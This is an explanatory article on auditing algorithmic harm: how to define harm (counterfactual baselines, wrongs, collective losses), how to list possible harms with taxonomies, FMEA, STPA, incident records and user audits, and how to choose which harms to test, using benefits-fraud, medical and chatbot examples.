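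In the benefits example, 95% of honest claimants keep their payments under the software, compared with 92% under the caseworkers. The software leaves between 0 and 50 people per 1,000 worse off than the caseworkers would have, depending on how many of the 50 who lose payments would also have lost them under the caseworkers. It leaves 40 to 50 worse off than the program that asks for payslips would have, and exactly 50 worse off than no screening, because every honest claimant would then have been paid.

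Kallus shows that knowing more about people can narrow the range. Suppose a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups with untreated survival rates of 90% and 10%, and treatment brings both to 80%. The treatment must then harm between 10% and 20% of the first group and at most 10% of the second, or between 5% and 15% of all patients. Average survival still rises from 50% to 80%, but the auditor now knows that the treatment kills some patients who would have lived without it.

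This limits which criteria an auditor can apply. "Nobody is worse off than before" is almost impossible to confirm, whereas "at most 5% are worse off" can be checked against the upper limit. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit where the true figure is unknown, which errs on the side of caution. (How to estimate p and q for a system already in use is a separate problem.)

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) prefer to define harm by average results. They show that comparing options by how many people are worse off can rank three options in a circle. In their invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than going untreated, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. Yet going untreated leaves at least two-thirds better off than weak antibiotics. This can happen because the count ignores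 how much each patient gains or loses, so a slightly worse infection counts as much as a death.

Defining harm as a lower average score for well-being removes the circle and lets a trial measure the result, but it makes treatments 1 and 2 equivalent again. An auditor can also remove the circle by using the same baseline for every comparison. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics harm at most half of the patients, and weak ones harm at least two-thirds.

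### Harm that would have happened anyway

The counterfactual definition gives odd results when a second cause would have done the same harm soon after the first. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, moments before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died either way, but it seems absurd to conclude that the drone did not harm them. A benefits agency could use the same reasoning to excuse its mistakes. Suppose a false fraud flag stops a woman's payment on Monday, and another faulty check would have stopped it on Tuesday. By the counterfactual definition, the flag did her almost no harm, and the second check did her none because it never ran.

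The definition also counts too many things as harm. If a diner doesn't tip, the waiter is worse off than if the diner had. That sounds like harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects a tip.

Beckers and colleagues therefore propose two conditions for harm. The person's outcome must fall below a default level of well-being, and taking the action rather than some alternative must have caused that outcome rather than a better one. In testing for causation, the analyst may hold fixed other things that actually happened. In the benefits case, if the analyst holds fixed that Tuesday's check did not stop the payment and removes Monday's flag, the woman gets her money, so the flag caused the loss. In the tipping case, the default includes a tip in America but not elsewhere, so failing to tip can count as harm only in America.

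The default against which an auditor judges harm often depends on what people are entitled to expect. Patients whom the American health-care algorithm passed over for extra help still received ordinary care. If ordinary care is the default, the algorithm merely failed to benefit them, but if people that ill should have had the extra help, it harmed them.

Whether someone counts as harmed also depends on which alternatives the analyst considers. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds. Because the manufacturer allows drivers ten seconds to respond to a warning, the car gives none and steers into a fence, injuring its driver, Bob. If the only other option was to hit the vehicle, the car harmed Bob but spared him something worse. Bob claims that with a warning he could have swerved and escaped unhurt. If a warning counts as an option,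 the manufacturer can no longer defend steering into the fence as the less harmful choice. An auditor who accepts the developer's list of options may therefore accept this kind of defence without considering safer alternatives.

Richens and colleagues object that this definition blames too many people. In their counterexample, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier because no rescue comes. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sniper would have shot the soldier, so he dies either way. But if the analyst holds fixed the fact that the second sniper did not shoot, a rescue would have succeeded, and the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues prefer to handle such cases by choosing which causal chains to count. Beckers and colleagues reply that this lets the analyst tailor the result, but their own default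 leaves similar room for tailoring. Neither team offers a general rule for making the choice.

### Wrongs and harms

Diberardino and colleagues draw on the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined a harm as a setback to someone's interests and a wrong as unjust, "morally indefensible" treatment. The two often coincide, but a company that uses software to choose whom to lay off may harm an employee without wronging her if the choice is justified. Cancer-screening software that misses a tumour harms the patient. On their account, using the software also wrongs him if doing so went against clinical evidence or best practice.

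People can also suffer a wrong without being worse off. In another of their examples, an algorithm rejects a job seeker because she belongs to a legally protected group. She dislikes the company, would have refused its offer, and happily takes a job elsewhere. An employer's software might secretly read a worker's private messages, find nothing and delete them, leaving his pay, health and prospects unchanged. An applicant who has to perform for a machine in a demeaning video interview may still get the job. An auditor who looks only for worse outcomes will miss all three wrongs.

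People arguably have an interest in privacy and self-respect, which would make violations of these harms too, and Feinberg thought that few wrongs are entirely harmless. But the choice of word affects what the auditor has to prove. To establish a harm, she needs evidence of an effect on someone's life, with the difficulties of baselines and ranges, whereas she can establish a wrong by showing that the organisation violated a rule or right. For example, an auditor could have found that Australia's Robodebt claims had no legal basis without measuring anyone's distress.

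Diberardino and colleagues advise designers to avoid wrongful harms first, then other harms that are foreseeable and systematic. They think keeping the two apart makes such judgments easier. That is optimistic, since people disagree about what is morally indefensible. An auditor can defend her judgment more easily when she can cite a law, a contract or the organisation's published policy.

### Losses that nobody notices

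Some harms are spread across so many people that no individual loses much. If a shopping site's ranking costs each of 10 million customers €1 a year, hardly anyone will complain, and an auditor who counts only losses above €10 will find no harm, even though the customers together lose €10 million a year. The counterfactual definition can cover this if the auditor adds up the losses before applying a threshold.

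Other collective harms are not the sum of individual losses. Suppose a news feed makes each of 10 million voters 0.1 percentage points less likely to vote. Nobody would notice, and those who stay at home may be no worse off, but about 10,000 fewer people would vote, which could decide a close election. Diberardino and colleagues note complaints that philosophers' accounts of harm are too individualistic, which is a particular weakness when a technology can operate worldwide. They quote a definition by the privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron that includes setbacks to society's interests as well as a person's. An auditor who adopts this definition has to name the shared interest, such as turnout, and measure it directly. The problem of a second cause that would have produced the same harm also arises here, because each platform can argue that voters would have seen the same material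 on another one.

### What each definition would put in the audit

As a test, suppose the auditor finds that the fraud software stops payments to some honest people whom caseworkers would have cleared, and to other honest people whose payments caseworkers would also have stopped. She also finds that it secretly reads claimants' private messages, but that this doesn't affect their payments.

| What the auditor counts | Honest people caseworkers would have cleared | Honest people caseworkers would also have stopped | Secret reading of messages |
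|---|---|---|---|
| People worse off than with caseworkers | In | Out | Out |
| People worse off than with no screening | In | In | Out |
| A worse average result than with caseworkers | Out | Out | Out |
| People who get less than they are entitled to, because of the software | In | In | Out |
| People wronged | In, if the stop was unjustified | In, if the stop was unjustified | In |

The auditor would include the messages in the first four rows only if she treated privacy as part of well-being or as an entitlement. If honest claimants in general came to trust the agency a little less, no row would cover that harm until she added a shared interest to the list.

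The caseworkers' average error rate is the easiest baseline to measure. A vendor would also choose it, because the software makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did and so would be found to cause no harm. An auditor can use this baseline and still report that 50 of every 1,000 honest claimants wrongly lose their payments. If she chooses her baselines before seeing the results and publishes them with the figures, readers can tell whether "no harm" means that the software hurt nobody or that it hurt fewer people than the caseworkers did.

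## Drawing up the list of possible harms

After deciding what counts as harm, an auditor has to list the harms a particular system could cause. She can look them up in a published taxonomy, work out how the system could fail, read records of past harm, or ask the people who use the system or are affected by its decisions. Each method reveals harms that the others tend to miss.

### Published taxonomies

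A taxonomy sorts harms that other people have already described. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) built the one in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* from 172 articles and reports, mostly by academic researchers. They found 85 papers by searching a computing database for phrases such as "algorithmic harm", added 125 sources through citations and further searches, and dropped 38 that were irrelevant or unavailable. Two researchers recorded the harms that each source described. The team then merged overlapping descriptions into five classes with 20 sub-types.

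| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | The system stereotypes or demeans a social group, or leaves it out | A woman who searches for "lesbian wedding" gets pictures of straight weddings |
| Allocative | The system withholds opportunities or resources from disadvantaged groups | Advertisers target housing advertisements by race, so minorities see fewer homes |
| Quality-of-service | The system works worse for some groups | Speech recognition has a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers |
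| Interpersonal | The system damages relationships, or a person's privacy, health or control over their life | An app keeps advertising maternity clothes to a woman who has had a miscarriage |
| Social-system | The system damages shared knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Automated accounts spread propaganda and make it look as if many people agree |

The first three classes are defined by differences between groups, so Robodebt's false debts would fit none of them if the errors fell evenly on everyone. An auditor would have to look under interpersonal harms, where Shelby and colleagues include lost control and diminished well-being. They also note there that profiling does more damage when people can't contest it. The focus on groups partly reflects the literature. The researchers searched for "allocative harm" and "representational harm" by name because those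 terms were already dominant in machine learning.

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) sorts 62 published audits by what the algorithm did wrong rather than by what happened to people. It uses four categories. Discrimination means treating or affecting people differently because of traits such as race, age or income. Distortion means presenting media in a way that obscures reality, as when a search engine favours one party's news. Exploitation is the improper use of personal information or other people's content, and misjudgement is a wrong prediction or classification.

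Distortion was the main subject of 29 of the audits, discrimination of 21, misjudgement of seven and exploitation of five. These figures reflect what researchers chose to study up to 2020 and don't measure how common each problem is. Bandy's search terms included "algorithmic bias" and "algorithmic fairness", which probably favoured audits of discrimination, yet two-thirds of the audits were mainly about something else. Academic auditors had already covered a wider range of harms than the firms that later audited New York's hiring tools.

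A category such as misjudgement is fairly easy to test for, but it doesn't specify who is harmed. Wrongly classifying someone as employed may be trivial if it changes which advertisements they see, but serious if a benefits agency relies on it. An auditor using Bandy's categories therefore has to add the consequences herself.

### How each step could fail

Safety engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s. The analyst lists everything a system or process is supposed to do and how each could go wrong. For each failure, she records the effect, the cause and how anyone would notice. She then scores the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the cause and the difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number".

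*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* gives a worked example of risk scoring. Faulty predictions from a model that is not robust score 3 for likelihood and 8 for severity. They score 10 for detection because they would probably go unnoticed. The risk priority number is the product of the three scores, 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. A hardware failure is rare and obvious, and its number is 1 × 5 × 1 = 5.

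*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) builds failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) into an audit for hospitals and software developers. The auditors first define what the software is for and how it should improve care. They then map the software and the clinical work around it, and use FMEA to list the risks. Finally, they collect data and documents, test the software, and decide whether to keep using it, restrict it or withdraw it.

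One example is a program that detects hip fractures in medical images. The auditor scored each risk for severity and likelihood on a scale of 1 to 4, where the top severity score meant a possible injury or death and the top likelihood score meant several failures a day. She didn't score how easily each failure could be detected, because hospital staff could not easily have noticed most of them and the scores would all have been similar.

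When the auditor read the program's errors, she noticed that many involved patients with abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease. She labelled all such cases in the data and found that the program's error rate on them was 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. A comparison by sex or ethnicity could easily have missed this. Liu and colleagues recommend confirming such findings in a larger sample, since an auditor who checks many small subgroups will find some high error rates by chance.

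Liu and colleagues value FMEA because it prompts careful thought, but warn that its results can be incomplete and hard to reproduce. The results also depend on how the analyst describes the system's purpose. An analyst who wrote that the American health-care algorithm was meant to predict costs, rather than find the sickest patients, would have found little wrong with it.

### Failures between parts that work

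People can also get hurt when every part of a system works correctly. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, looks for what *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) calls "unsafe interactions between correctly functioning components". *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapted STPA for machine learning. One of its three cases is a Dutch program, still in development, that warns doctors when a premature baby may be getting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

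The analysis has four steps:

1. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, meaning damage to anything that the people involved value. For the sepsis alert, these were a baby's death or injury, wasted time, damage to the doctor's reputation and a breach of patient privacy. She then lists the hazards that could lead to them, such as a wrong diagnosis.
2. She draws a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back. Doctors normally decide what to do about an alert, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the alert in effect controls the doctor.
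3. She takes each action in the diagram and asks what would happen if it were missing, wrong, too early, too late, too brief or too long. A doctor might order the blood test too late, for instance.
4. She asks why that could happen. Perhaps the doctor doesn't understand what set off the alarm, or the developers never spoke to the people who collected the data. Each answer leads to a safety requirement.

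Rismani, Dobbe and Moon point out that a baby could die because a doctor trusted the alert too much or misread it, even if an audit found the alert's accuracy or fairness acceptable. They identified this danger by analysis and did not observe it in a hospital.

An earlier study, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), applied both methods to the same kind of system, a program that generates images from text. It examined how a company prepares the training data, how it combines the model with other software, and how artists use the result. For data preparation alone, FMEA produced 22 possible failures and STPA 22 unsafe actions.

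Both lists included a filter meant to remove foreign-language text that also removes new English words. Marginalised groups often coin these words, so the program might not recognise the language of artists from those groups. Only STPA revealed problems between teams, such as the staff responsible for ethics sending their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use. FMEA missed these problems because it followed the data from filter to filter and did not cover the meetings between the people who designed the filters.

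The comparison was small. The same lead author did all the analyses, so ideas from one could have influenced another, and none of the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The researchers also did not check whether the failures they listed had happened.

STPA can also miss harms. It describes relationships in terms of control and feedback, which is a poor fit for collaboration or social influence, and analysts can leave people out of the diagram. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), which drew on interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies, concluded that STPA and failure mode and effects analysis could both give risk assessments a useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

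### Records of past harm

An auditor can read about past failures instead of imagining possible ones. Sources include complaints, appeals, court cases, hospital registers of adverse events, and the public incident database that yielded the 283 cases of broken technology. For example, an agency planning to match benefit claims against tax records could learn from Robodebt to consider harms to people with irregular earnings.

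Medicine has the most developed model for collecting such records. Regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval because wider use can reveal side effects that the trials missed. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* argues for monitoring medical AI in a similar way. Researchers can also ask patients directly. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* mentions questionnaires in which people report harm after talking to a mental health chatbot. Liu and colleagues want hospitals to report near misses as well, because another hospital may lack the safeguard that caught the mistake.

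A harm gets into the records only if someone notices it, connects it with the system and has somewhere to report it. Reports can also get lost, as with New York City's misdirected calls about hiring tools. A new kind of system will have no records. The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to how often a harm occurs, but an auditor needs only one credible report to put a harm on the list.

### What users notice

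Complaints often surprise product teams even after a thorough audit, according to earlier research cited in *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021). *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) notes that users of search engines, review sites and translation software have exposed harmful behaviour that expert auditors had missed. One likely reason is that people use these systems every day in situations an auditor would not think to test.

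In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people, recruited through a university, to audit a search engine for Wikipedia. Participants did not need any knowledge of AI. For the query "famous doctor", one of the two ranking programs got a perfect 1.0 on a standard measure of relevance, which rewards a search engine for putting relevant results first. Participants raised concerns that this score did not cover. They noticed that the doctors listed were mostly men and mostly European, wanted to know where the articles came from, and asked for a way to report harmful results.

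It is less clear whether experts would have missed these problems, because the researchers compared the participants' findings with a score, not an expert audit. Measures of fairness in search rankings already exist, and an expert using one might well have noticed the lack of women. The organisers had also started by showing participants a search for "chemist" with the same lack of diversity.

The researchers planted a problem by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of an unrelated biography, which moved it from 17th place into the top five results for "Tylenol". Participants at first accepted the results as genuine, and grew suspicious only after the organisers repeatedly asked them to look more closely. Rezk and colleagues think the program's earlier good results had made people less critical.

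Users may notice more when they can discuss what they find. In *WeAudit* (2025), 17 people posted 62 comments on 43 reports about AI image generators. One commenter pointed out that a model drew huge houses for white people and small, dark-coloured ones for Black people. All the industry practitioners who reviewed the material found useful points in the discussions that were not in the original reports, and one valued seeing why people disagreed.

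The people a system affects are often not its users. Caseworkers use fraud-detection software, but the claimants it flags may never see it, so an auditor has to go and find them. Each person also knows only her own case, so a job applicant could not detect systemic rejection on her own. (How much authority affected people should have over the final list is a separate question.)

### Two lists for one chatbot

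Suppose an auditor draws up two lists of harms for a commercial chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner, one list from the five classes and the other using STPA.

She goes through the taxonomy class by class. The chatbot's female characters might always be submissive, which would be a representational harm. If the chatbot misunderstands people who write in dialect, they have to rephrase their messages, which is a quality-of-service harm. Intimate conversations could leak, or a user could stop seeing friends. Running the chatbot for millions of people also takes a lot of electricity. She can't think of a convincing allocative harm, so she leaves that class empty.

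For STPA, she starts with three losses: a user's life, friendships and privacy. Her diagram shows the company updating the model, a safety filter controlling when a crisis line number is displayed, and the chatbot sending messages to the user. The company's main feedback is how long people spend in the app.

She then varies each action. The filter might respond too late because it reads each message separately and misses hints of suicide that a user spreads over a week. It might respond too early, at any mention of sadness, so that users learn to hide their distress. The company might change the chatbot's personality overnight, which could devastate someone who depends on it. The chatbot might keep sending "I miss you" to a user who is trying to cut down. The company would not find out, because time spent in the app goes up both when people enjoy it and when they can't stop.

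| Possible harm | From the taxonomy | From STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Female characters are always submissive | Yes | No |
| People who write in dialect have to rephrase | Yes | No |
| Electricity use damages the environment | Yes | No |
| Intimate conversations leak | Yes | Yes, when the filter sends flagged chats to reviewers with names attached |
| A user stops seeing friends | Yes | Yes, when messages keep coming after the user tries to cut down |
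| The crisis number appears too late or too early | No | Yes |
| An update changes the chatbot's personality overnight | No | Yes |

Another auditor could produce different lists. The crisis number would fit under "diminished health and well-being" in the taxonomy, but that phrase alone would probably not lead anyone to test week-long conversations. STPA could have covered the submissive characters if the auditor had included women's dignity among the losses. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon recommend using existing taxonomies, along with regulations and research with the communities concerned, to identify the losses in the first step. The auditor would then get the taxonomy's breadth and STPA's detail about when and why each harm could happen.

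### Copied, incomplete and overlong lists

A useful entry in the list names the people harmed, what the system does to them, and the circumstances. For example, "the filter misses a user who hints at suicide over several days" gives the auditor something to test, while "harm to well-being" could go into any report about a chatbot. An auditor can copy general entries from a taxonomy without learning anything about the system, because a phrase like "may cause representational harm" is true of almost any software that produces words or pictures. Shelby and colleagues quote an earlier complaint that practitioners refer to "harms broadly, without specifying" who or what is harmed.

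A taxonomy that seems complete can discourage people from looking for harms it leaves out. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could limit practitioners' imagination in this way. They also say that their sources mostly reflect European and similar worldviews and leave out the work of community campaigners. In 2022 the research institute Data & Society held a workshop on harms that AI governance had neglected while focusing on privacy and unfairness. The institute's *The Social Life of Algorithmic Harms* mentions examples from medicine, child protection and the natural environment. Auditors can reduce the risk of missing harms by writing their own list before they open a taxonomy, and by repeating the exercise when the developer retrains the model or people start using it for something new.

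Thorough methods can take many hours and produce long lists. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues listed 36 possible failures and 38 unsafe actions for just two of the three stages they examined, data preparation and combining the model with other software, and they did not try to be exhaustive. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, or 60 to 72 hours for all six, before anyone tested the entries. Using a taxonomy can also produce a long list. If an auditor considers all 20 sub-types of harm for each of five groups of users and four features of a product, she has 400 combinations.

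Many of the harms on the list will overlap, and the auditor can merge any that the same test would cover, but she will still have to choose which of the rest to test. If she publishes the full list, including the harms she decided not to test, other people can challenge those decisions.

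## Choosing which harms the audit will test

An auditor with dozens of possible harms on her list may have time to test only a few. She can start with those that would hurt people most, affect the most people, be hardest to undo or happen most often. The law may require her to test some harms, and she may have to leave out others because she can't get evidence that would show whether they occur.

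A legal duty often leaves open much of the choice about which harms to test. A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from discriminating unfairly through algorithms. It protects nine characteristics, including race and disability, and applies to at least six stages of the business, from marketing to claims, giving at least 54 combinations to examine. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, an article on the methods of the audit firm ORCAA, describes how the state's insurance regulator narrowed these down with the firm's help. The regulator began with racial and ethnic discrimination in life insurers' decisions about whom to insure and at what price.

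### Scale, scope and irremediability

Companies face a similar choice under the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, which are not legally binding, a company that cannot deal with all its harmful effects at once should begin with the most severe. The United Nations' guide to the principles, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), explains that severity depends on scale, scope and irremediability. Scale is how grave the effect is, scope is how many people it reaches, and irremediability is any limit on restoring those people to a situation at least as good as the one they were in before.

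An effect can count as severe on any one of these grounds. Compensation matters only so far as it can restore what people lost. A benefits agency can repay a family €300 it wrongly withheld, but that won't recover a flat the family lost in the meantime.

Delay can also make a harm harder to undo. In the guide's example, a company unfairly dismisses workers and takes so long to correct this that they move away to find other jobs and become harder to reinstate. An auditor therefore has a reason to test some harms early, even if they are still minor.

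Likelihood counts for less here than in ordinary risk management. A company may consider how probable a future effect is, but it cannot give a severe effect lower priority merely because it is unlikely. Whether it may wait depends largely on whether it could repair the damage afterwards. The guide also recommends that companies consider groups at higher risk, such as children and ethnic minorities, whom a late response could hurt disproportionately.

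The UN test ranks harms by how soon a company should act on them, but an auditor has to decide which ones to test. If the agency's records already show that it paid 5,000 honest claimants late, the agency should fix the problem at once, but the auditor would learn little by measuring it again. Her time is better spent on a severe harm whose extent nobody knows. A company is also expected to address every harm eventually, whereas an auditor has a deadline and may never test the lowest-ranked ones.

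### The Ethical Matrix

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who founded ORCAA in 2016, uses a grid called the Ethical Matrix to choose what to test. She and a co-author adapted it from a framework by the bioethicist Ben Mepham. In *Dealing with High Impact AI*, O'Neil (2023) explains that the auditor first defines the use case, meaning where and when someone uses the system, on whom, and for which decisions. The auditor then asks people from each affected group how the system could fail or succeed for them, checks which of their concerns are real, and decides which are most urgent.

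The grid has a row for each group and a column for each concern. A group whose members have different concerns gets more than one row. For example, O'Neil's *Algorithmic Stakeholders* gives older applicants and disabled applicants their own rows in a grid for a hiring tool. For each cell, the auditor considers how likely the concern is to come true, how many people it would hurt and how badly. The auditor then colours the cell red if the group could suffer grave harm or the system would break a hard constraint such as a law, yellow if there is a lesser ethical worry, and green if there is none.

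A matrix for a welfare-fraud screen might look like this:

| | Payments to honest people stop | Software secretly reads messages | Fraud goes undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants with savings | Yellow | Red | Green |
| Honest claimants without savings | Red | Red | Green |
| The agency | Yellow | Red | Yellow |

Someone without savings could lose their home after a month without benefits, while someone with savings would only be inconvenienced. An auditor who compared only men with women, or one ethnic group with another, might never distinguish claimants with savings from those without. The column on messages is red throughout because, in this example, the law forbids the agency to read them.

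The article on ORCAA's methods applies the matrix to Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association took offline in 2023 after it gave users diet advice. Two cells are red, one for harmful advice to visitors with eating disorders and one for the association's loss of public trust. The article claims that an audit of this kind could have prevented the failure. But the matrix was filled in after the failure, using imagined stakeholder concerns instead of interviews, so the example is weak evidence that the method would have predicted the problem.

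Damage to the association's reputation, in the second red cell, also has the same colour as a patient's relapse. The UN guide separates the two because a company's human-rights risks are those it poses to people, not those it faces itself. A client paying for an audit will care about its own row. The auditor can keep that row in the matrix and still choose her tests from the rows for the people the system could hurt.

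O'Neil concedes that the conversation about each cell is subjective and would go differently with other participants. She presents the matrix as a way to make sure nobody has overlooked an obvious problem. The matrix probably achieves this modest aim better than a checklist would, but an auditor with four red cells can't use it to decide which to test first.

### Scoring three harms

Scores can rank the red cells. In an invented example, a fraud screen covers 100,000 honest claimants and wrongly stops payments to 5,000 of them. Most get their money some weeks late, but 50 lose their homes. There is also a small chance that the software secretly reads claimants' messages. The auditor has time to test only one harm, so she rates each from 1 to 5 for severity and for likelihood, then multiplies the two ratings.

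| Possible harm | Severity | Likelihood | Severity × likelihood | Doubled if irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A payment arrives weeks late | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| A claimant loses their home | 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| The software reads private messages | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Simple multiplication gives late payments a score of 10 and the loss of a home a score of 8, so late payments come first. If the auditor doubles the score of any harm that nobody can fully undo, the loss of a home comes first instead. Any multiplier above 1.25 would have the same effect.

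She could also decide that certain harms are unacceptable, however unlikely they are. If secret reading of messages is one of them, she tests for it first despite its score of 3. Each of the three rules therefore selects a different harm, and an auditor could defend using any of them.

The UN's human rights office supports absolute limits of this kind. According to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, it wants states to give up or ban AI systems whose serious risks they cannot effectively reduce, and it names welfare as an area that needs stronger safeguards. But an auditor has to use such limits sparingly. If she declares ten harms unacceptable at any likelihood, she again has to choose among them, and a remote chance of a technical breach could take up the time she needed for the evictions.

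### What the scores hide

The numbers from 1 to 5 are only ranks, so a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. The auditor could just as well label the five severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A lost home would then score 8 × 2 = 16 and a late payment 2 × 5 = 10, which would reverse their order even though she had learned nothing new about the system.

The likelihood scores distort the comparison too. Late payments affect 5,000 people and evictions affect 50, a ratio of 100 to 1, but the scores of 5 and 2 shrink it to 2.5 to 1. With the real counts, late payments would rank as the greater total harm unless losing a home is more than 100 times as bad as being paid late. Somebody should make that judgment openly, but the table leaves it implicit in the severity scores of 4 and 2.

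The ranking also depends on how the auditor divides her list of harms. If she splits lost homes into evictions by landlords and repossessions by banks, each is rarer and might score only 1 for likelihood, so each gets an overall score of 4 instead of 8.

The scores leave out other facts entirely. A likelihood score of 2 per claimant is the same whether the system serves a town with 1,000 claimants or a country with a million. The 5,000 late payments could be one each for 5,000 people or ten each for 500. The scores also don't show whether they are based on years of records or a guess, although a guess is the better reason to run a test.

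Scores are still useful because a critic can dispute a specific score more easily than an auditor's general impression. They are most informative when the auditor publishes the estimates and reasons behind them, and says whether a plausible change in a single number would change her choice of harms to test.

### The case for narrow audits

Professional auditors put another question ahead of severity, which is whether anyone can check the harm at all. ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, lists five characteristics that international standards expect of audit criteria:

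- Relevant criteria help the people who read the report to make decisions.
- Complete criteria leave out nothing that could change the conclusion.
- Reliable criteria lead similarly qualified auditors to reasonably consistent results.
- Neutral criteria do not tilt the conclusion.
- Understandable criteria do not leave readers with significantly different interpretations.

The criterion "The system respects claimants' dignity" is unreliable because two competent auditors could examine the same agency and disagree about whether it passes. The criterion "The agency restores 95% of wrongly stopped payments within ten days of a complaint" is reliable and easy to understand, but it is incomplete because it doesn't cover people who never complained.

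ICAEW also offers a test for whether a law is too vague to serve as criteria. The auditor asks whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared under the law. If they could, management must write down how it has applied the law, and the auditor judges the company against both the law and that document. Offering a lower level of assurance does not solve the problem, because criteria that are unsuitable for a high level are also unsuitable for a lower one.

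The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that when Ernst & Young audited Facebook under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), it had to supplement many of the Act's obligations with Facebook's own benchmarks, legal interpretations or definitions of ambiguous terms. The institute considers this an important way to clarify expectations. But it also lets the company help set the standards it is audited against, and a company that can define "reasonable" mitigation for itself will seldom fail to meet that definition.

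Audits of the Act's narrower duties have gone more smoothly. As Albert notes, platforms did consistently well on the duty to keep the documents behind their risk assessments, which is relatively easy to check. The exception was X, whose auditor reached no conclusion because it could not verify that X had kept the documents or had ever produced them. The criterion was precise enough to reveal this problem, but a platform could also meet it by keeping the documents behind a worthless assessment.

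Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies, along with audits by journalists, regulators, campaigners and others, and found that specific audits tended to have more effect. An auditor who names a target and says what it should change is harder to ignore. By contrast, they cite ORCAA's audit of the hiring company HireVue, which critics called too general to support a specific allegation or a demand for remedy. HireVue had commissioned the audit and set its scope.

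Birhane and colleagues hold that some of AI's effects on society are "not amenable to audits", such as the chilling effect of surveillance and the concentration of corporate power. Suppose a city installs face recognition and some residents stop going to protests. An auditor can measure how often the cameras misidentify people, but the residents who stayed home left no record to examine. Birhane and colleagues think campaigns against such harms will probably need arguments about morality or rights. They do not conclude that all audits should be narrow, since too narrow a scope can hide the wider causes of a problem.

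Another argument for leaving such harms out is that a pass can mislead. If an auditor certifies that a news feed does "no significant harm to public debate", readers may believe her, whereas a report that lists the harm as untested leaves the question open.

### Auditing procedures and remedies

An auditor can often examine what an organisation does about a harm without measuring the harm itself. Accountants already do this with bribery. ICAEW lists anti-bribery procedures among the subjects auditors can assess, even though nobody has a reliable count of the bribes a company's staff have paid. The auditor checks whether the company has described its procedures fairly, whether they are suitable, and whether staff followed them.

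Lam and colleagues, who favour narrow audits, take this approach in their own audits of hiring tools under New York City's Local Law 144. The law requires only impact ratios, but their criteria also require the audited company to make someone accountable for the risk of bias and to have completed a risk assessment. The accountable person must have enough influence to change the product, and there must be evidence that they have done the job. The risk assessment can also improve the measurement. In their example, if the assessment finds that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should ask whether the company's impact ratios take that into account.

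Remedies are often easier to check than the distress they are meant to relieve. An auditor of the fraud screen might have no good way to measure distress, but she could draw 100 cases in which the agency wrongly stopped a payment. For each case, she would check whether the claimant was given a reason, whether someone with the power to reverse the decision reviewed it, and how long the money took to arrive.

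If an audit checks only procedure, an organisation can pass by following a procedure that achieves nothing. In the first round of audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA), auditors mostly checked procedure, and most platforms passed. Similarly, an agency can meet the criterion "the agency has an appeals process" even if the process doesn't work. An auditor learns much more from the criterion "in nine of ten sampled cases, the agency restored the payment before the next rent was due", because the agency can meet it only if the process works.

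A common compromise is to leave diffuse harms to an impact assessment. The auditor then checks whether the organisation assessed the harm and acted as it promised. Most laws let organisations assess themselves, so the harm may never be examined by anyone independent. The distinction between audits and impact assessments is also unclear. *Addressing the regulatory gap* notes that a review of impact assessments counted bias checks as impact assessments, although bias is the standard subject of a narrow audit.

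### Environmental costs and data workers

Some of the disputed harms happen before a system makes any decision, while a company is building it or supplying it with power. Greenhouse gas emissions are among the easier ones to measure. ICAEW includes them in its examples of what auditors can assess, with an established protocol for quantifying them, so an auditor can't dismiss them as too vague to test. *Addressing the regulatory gap* suggests that audits may need to cover ecological harms because AI systems depend on the natural environment as well as on technology and people.

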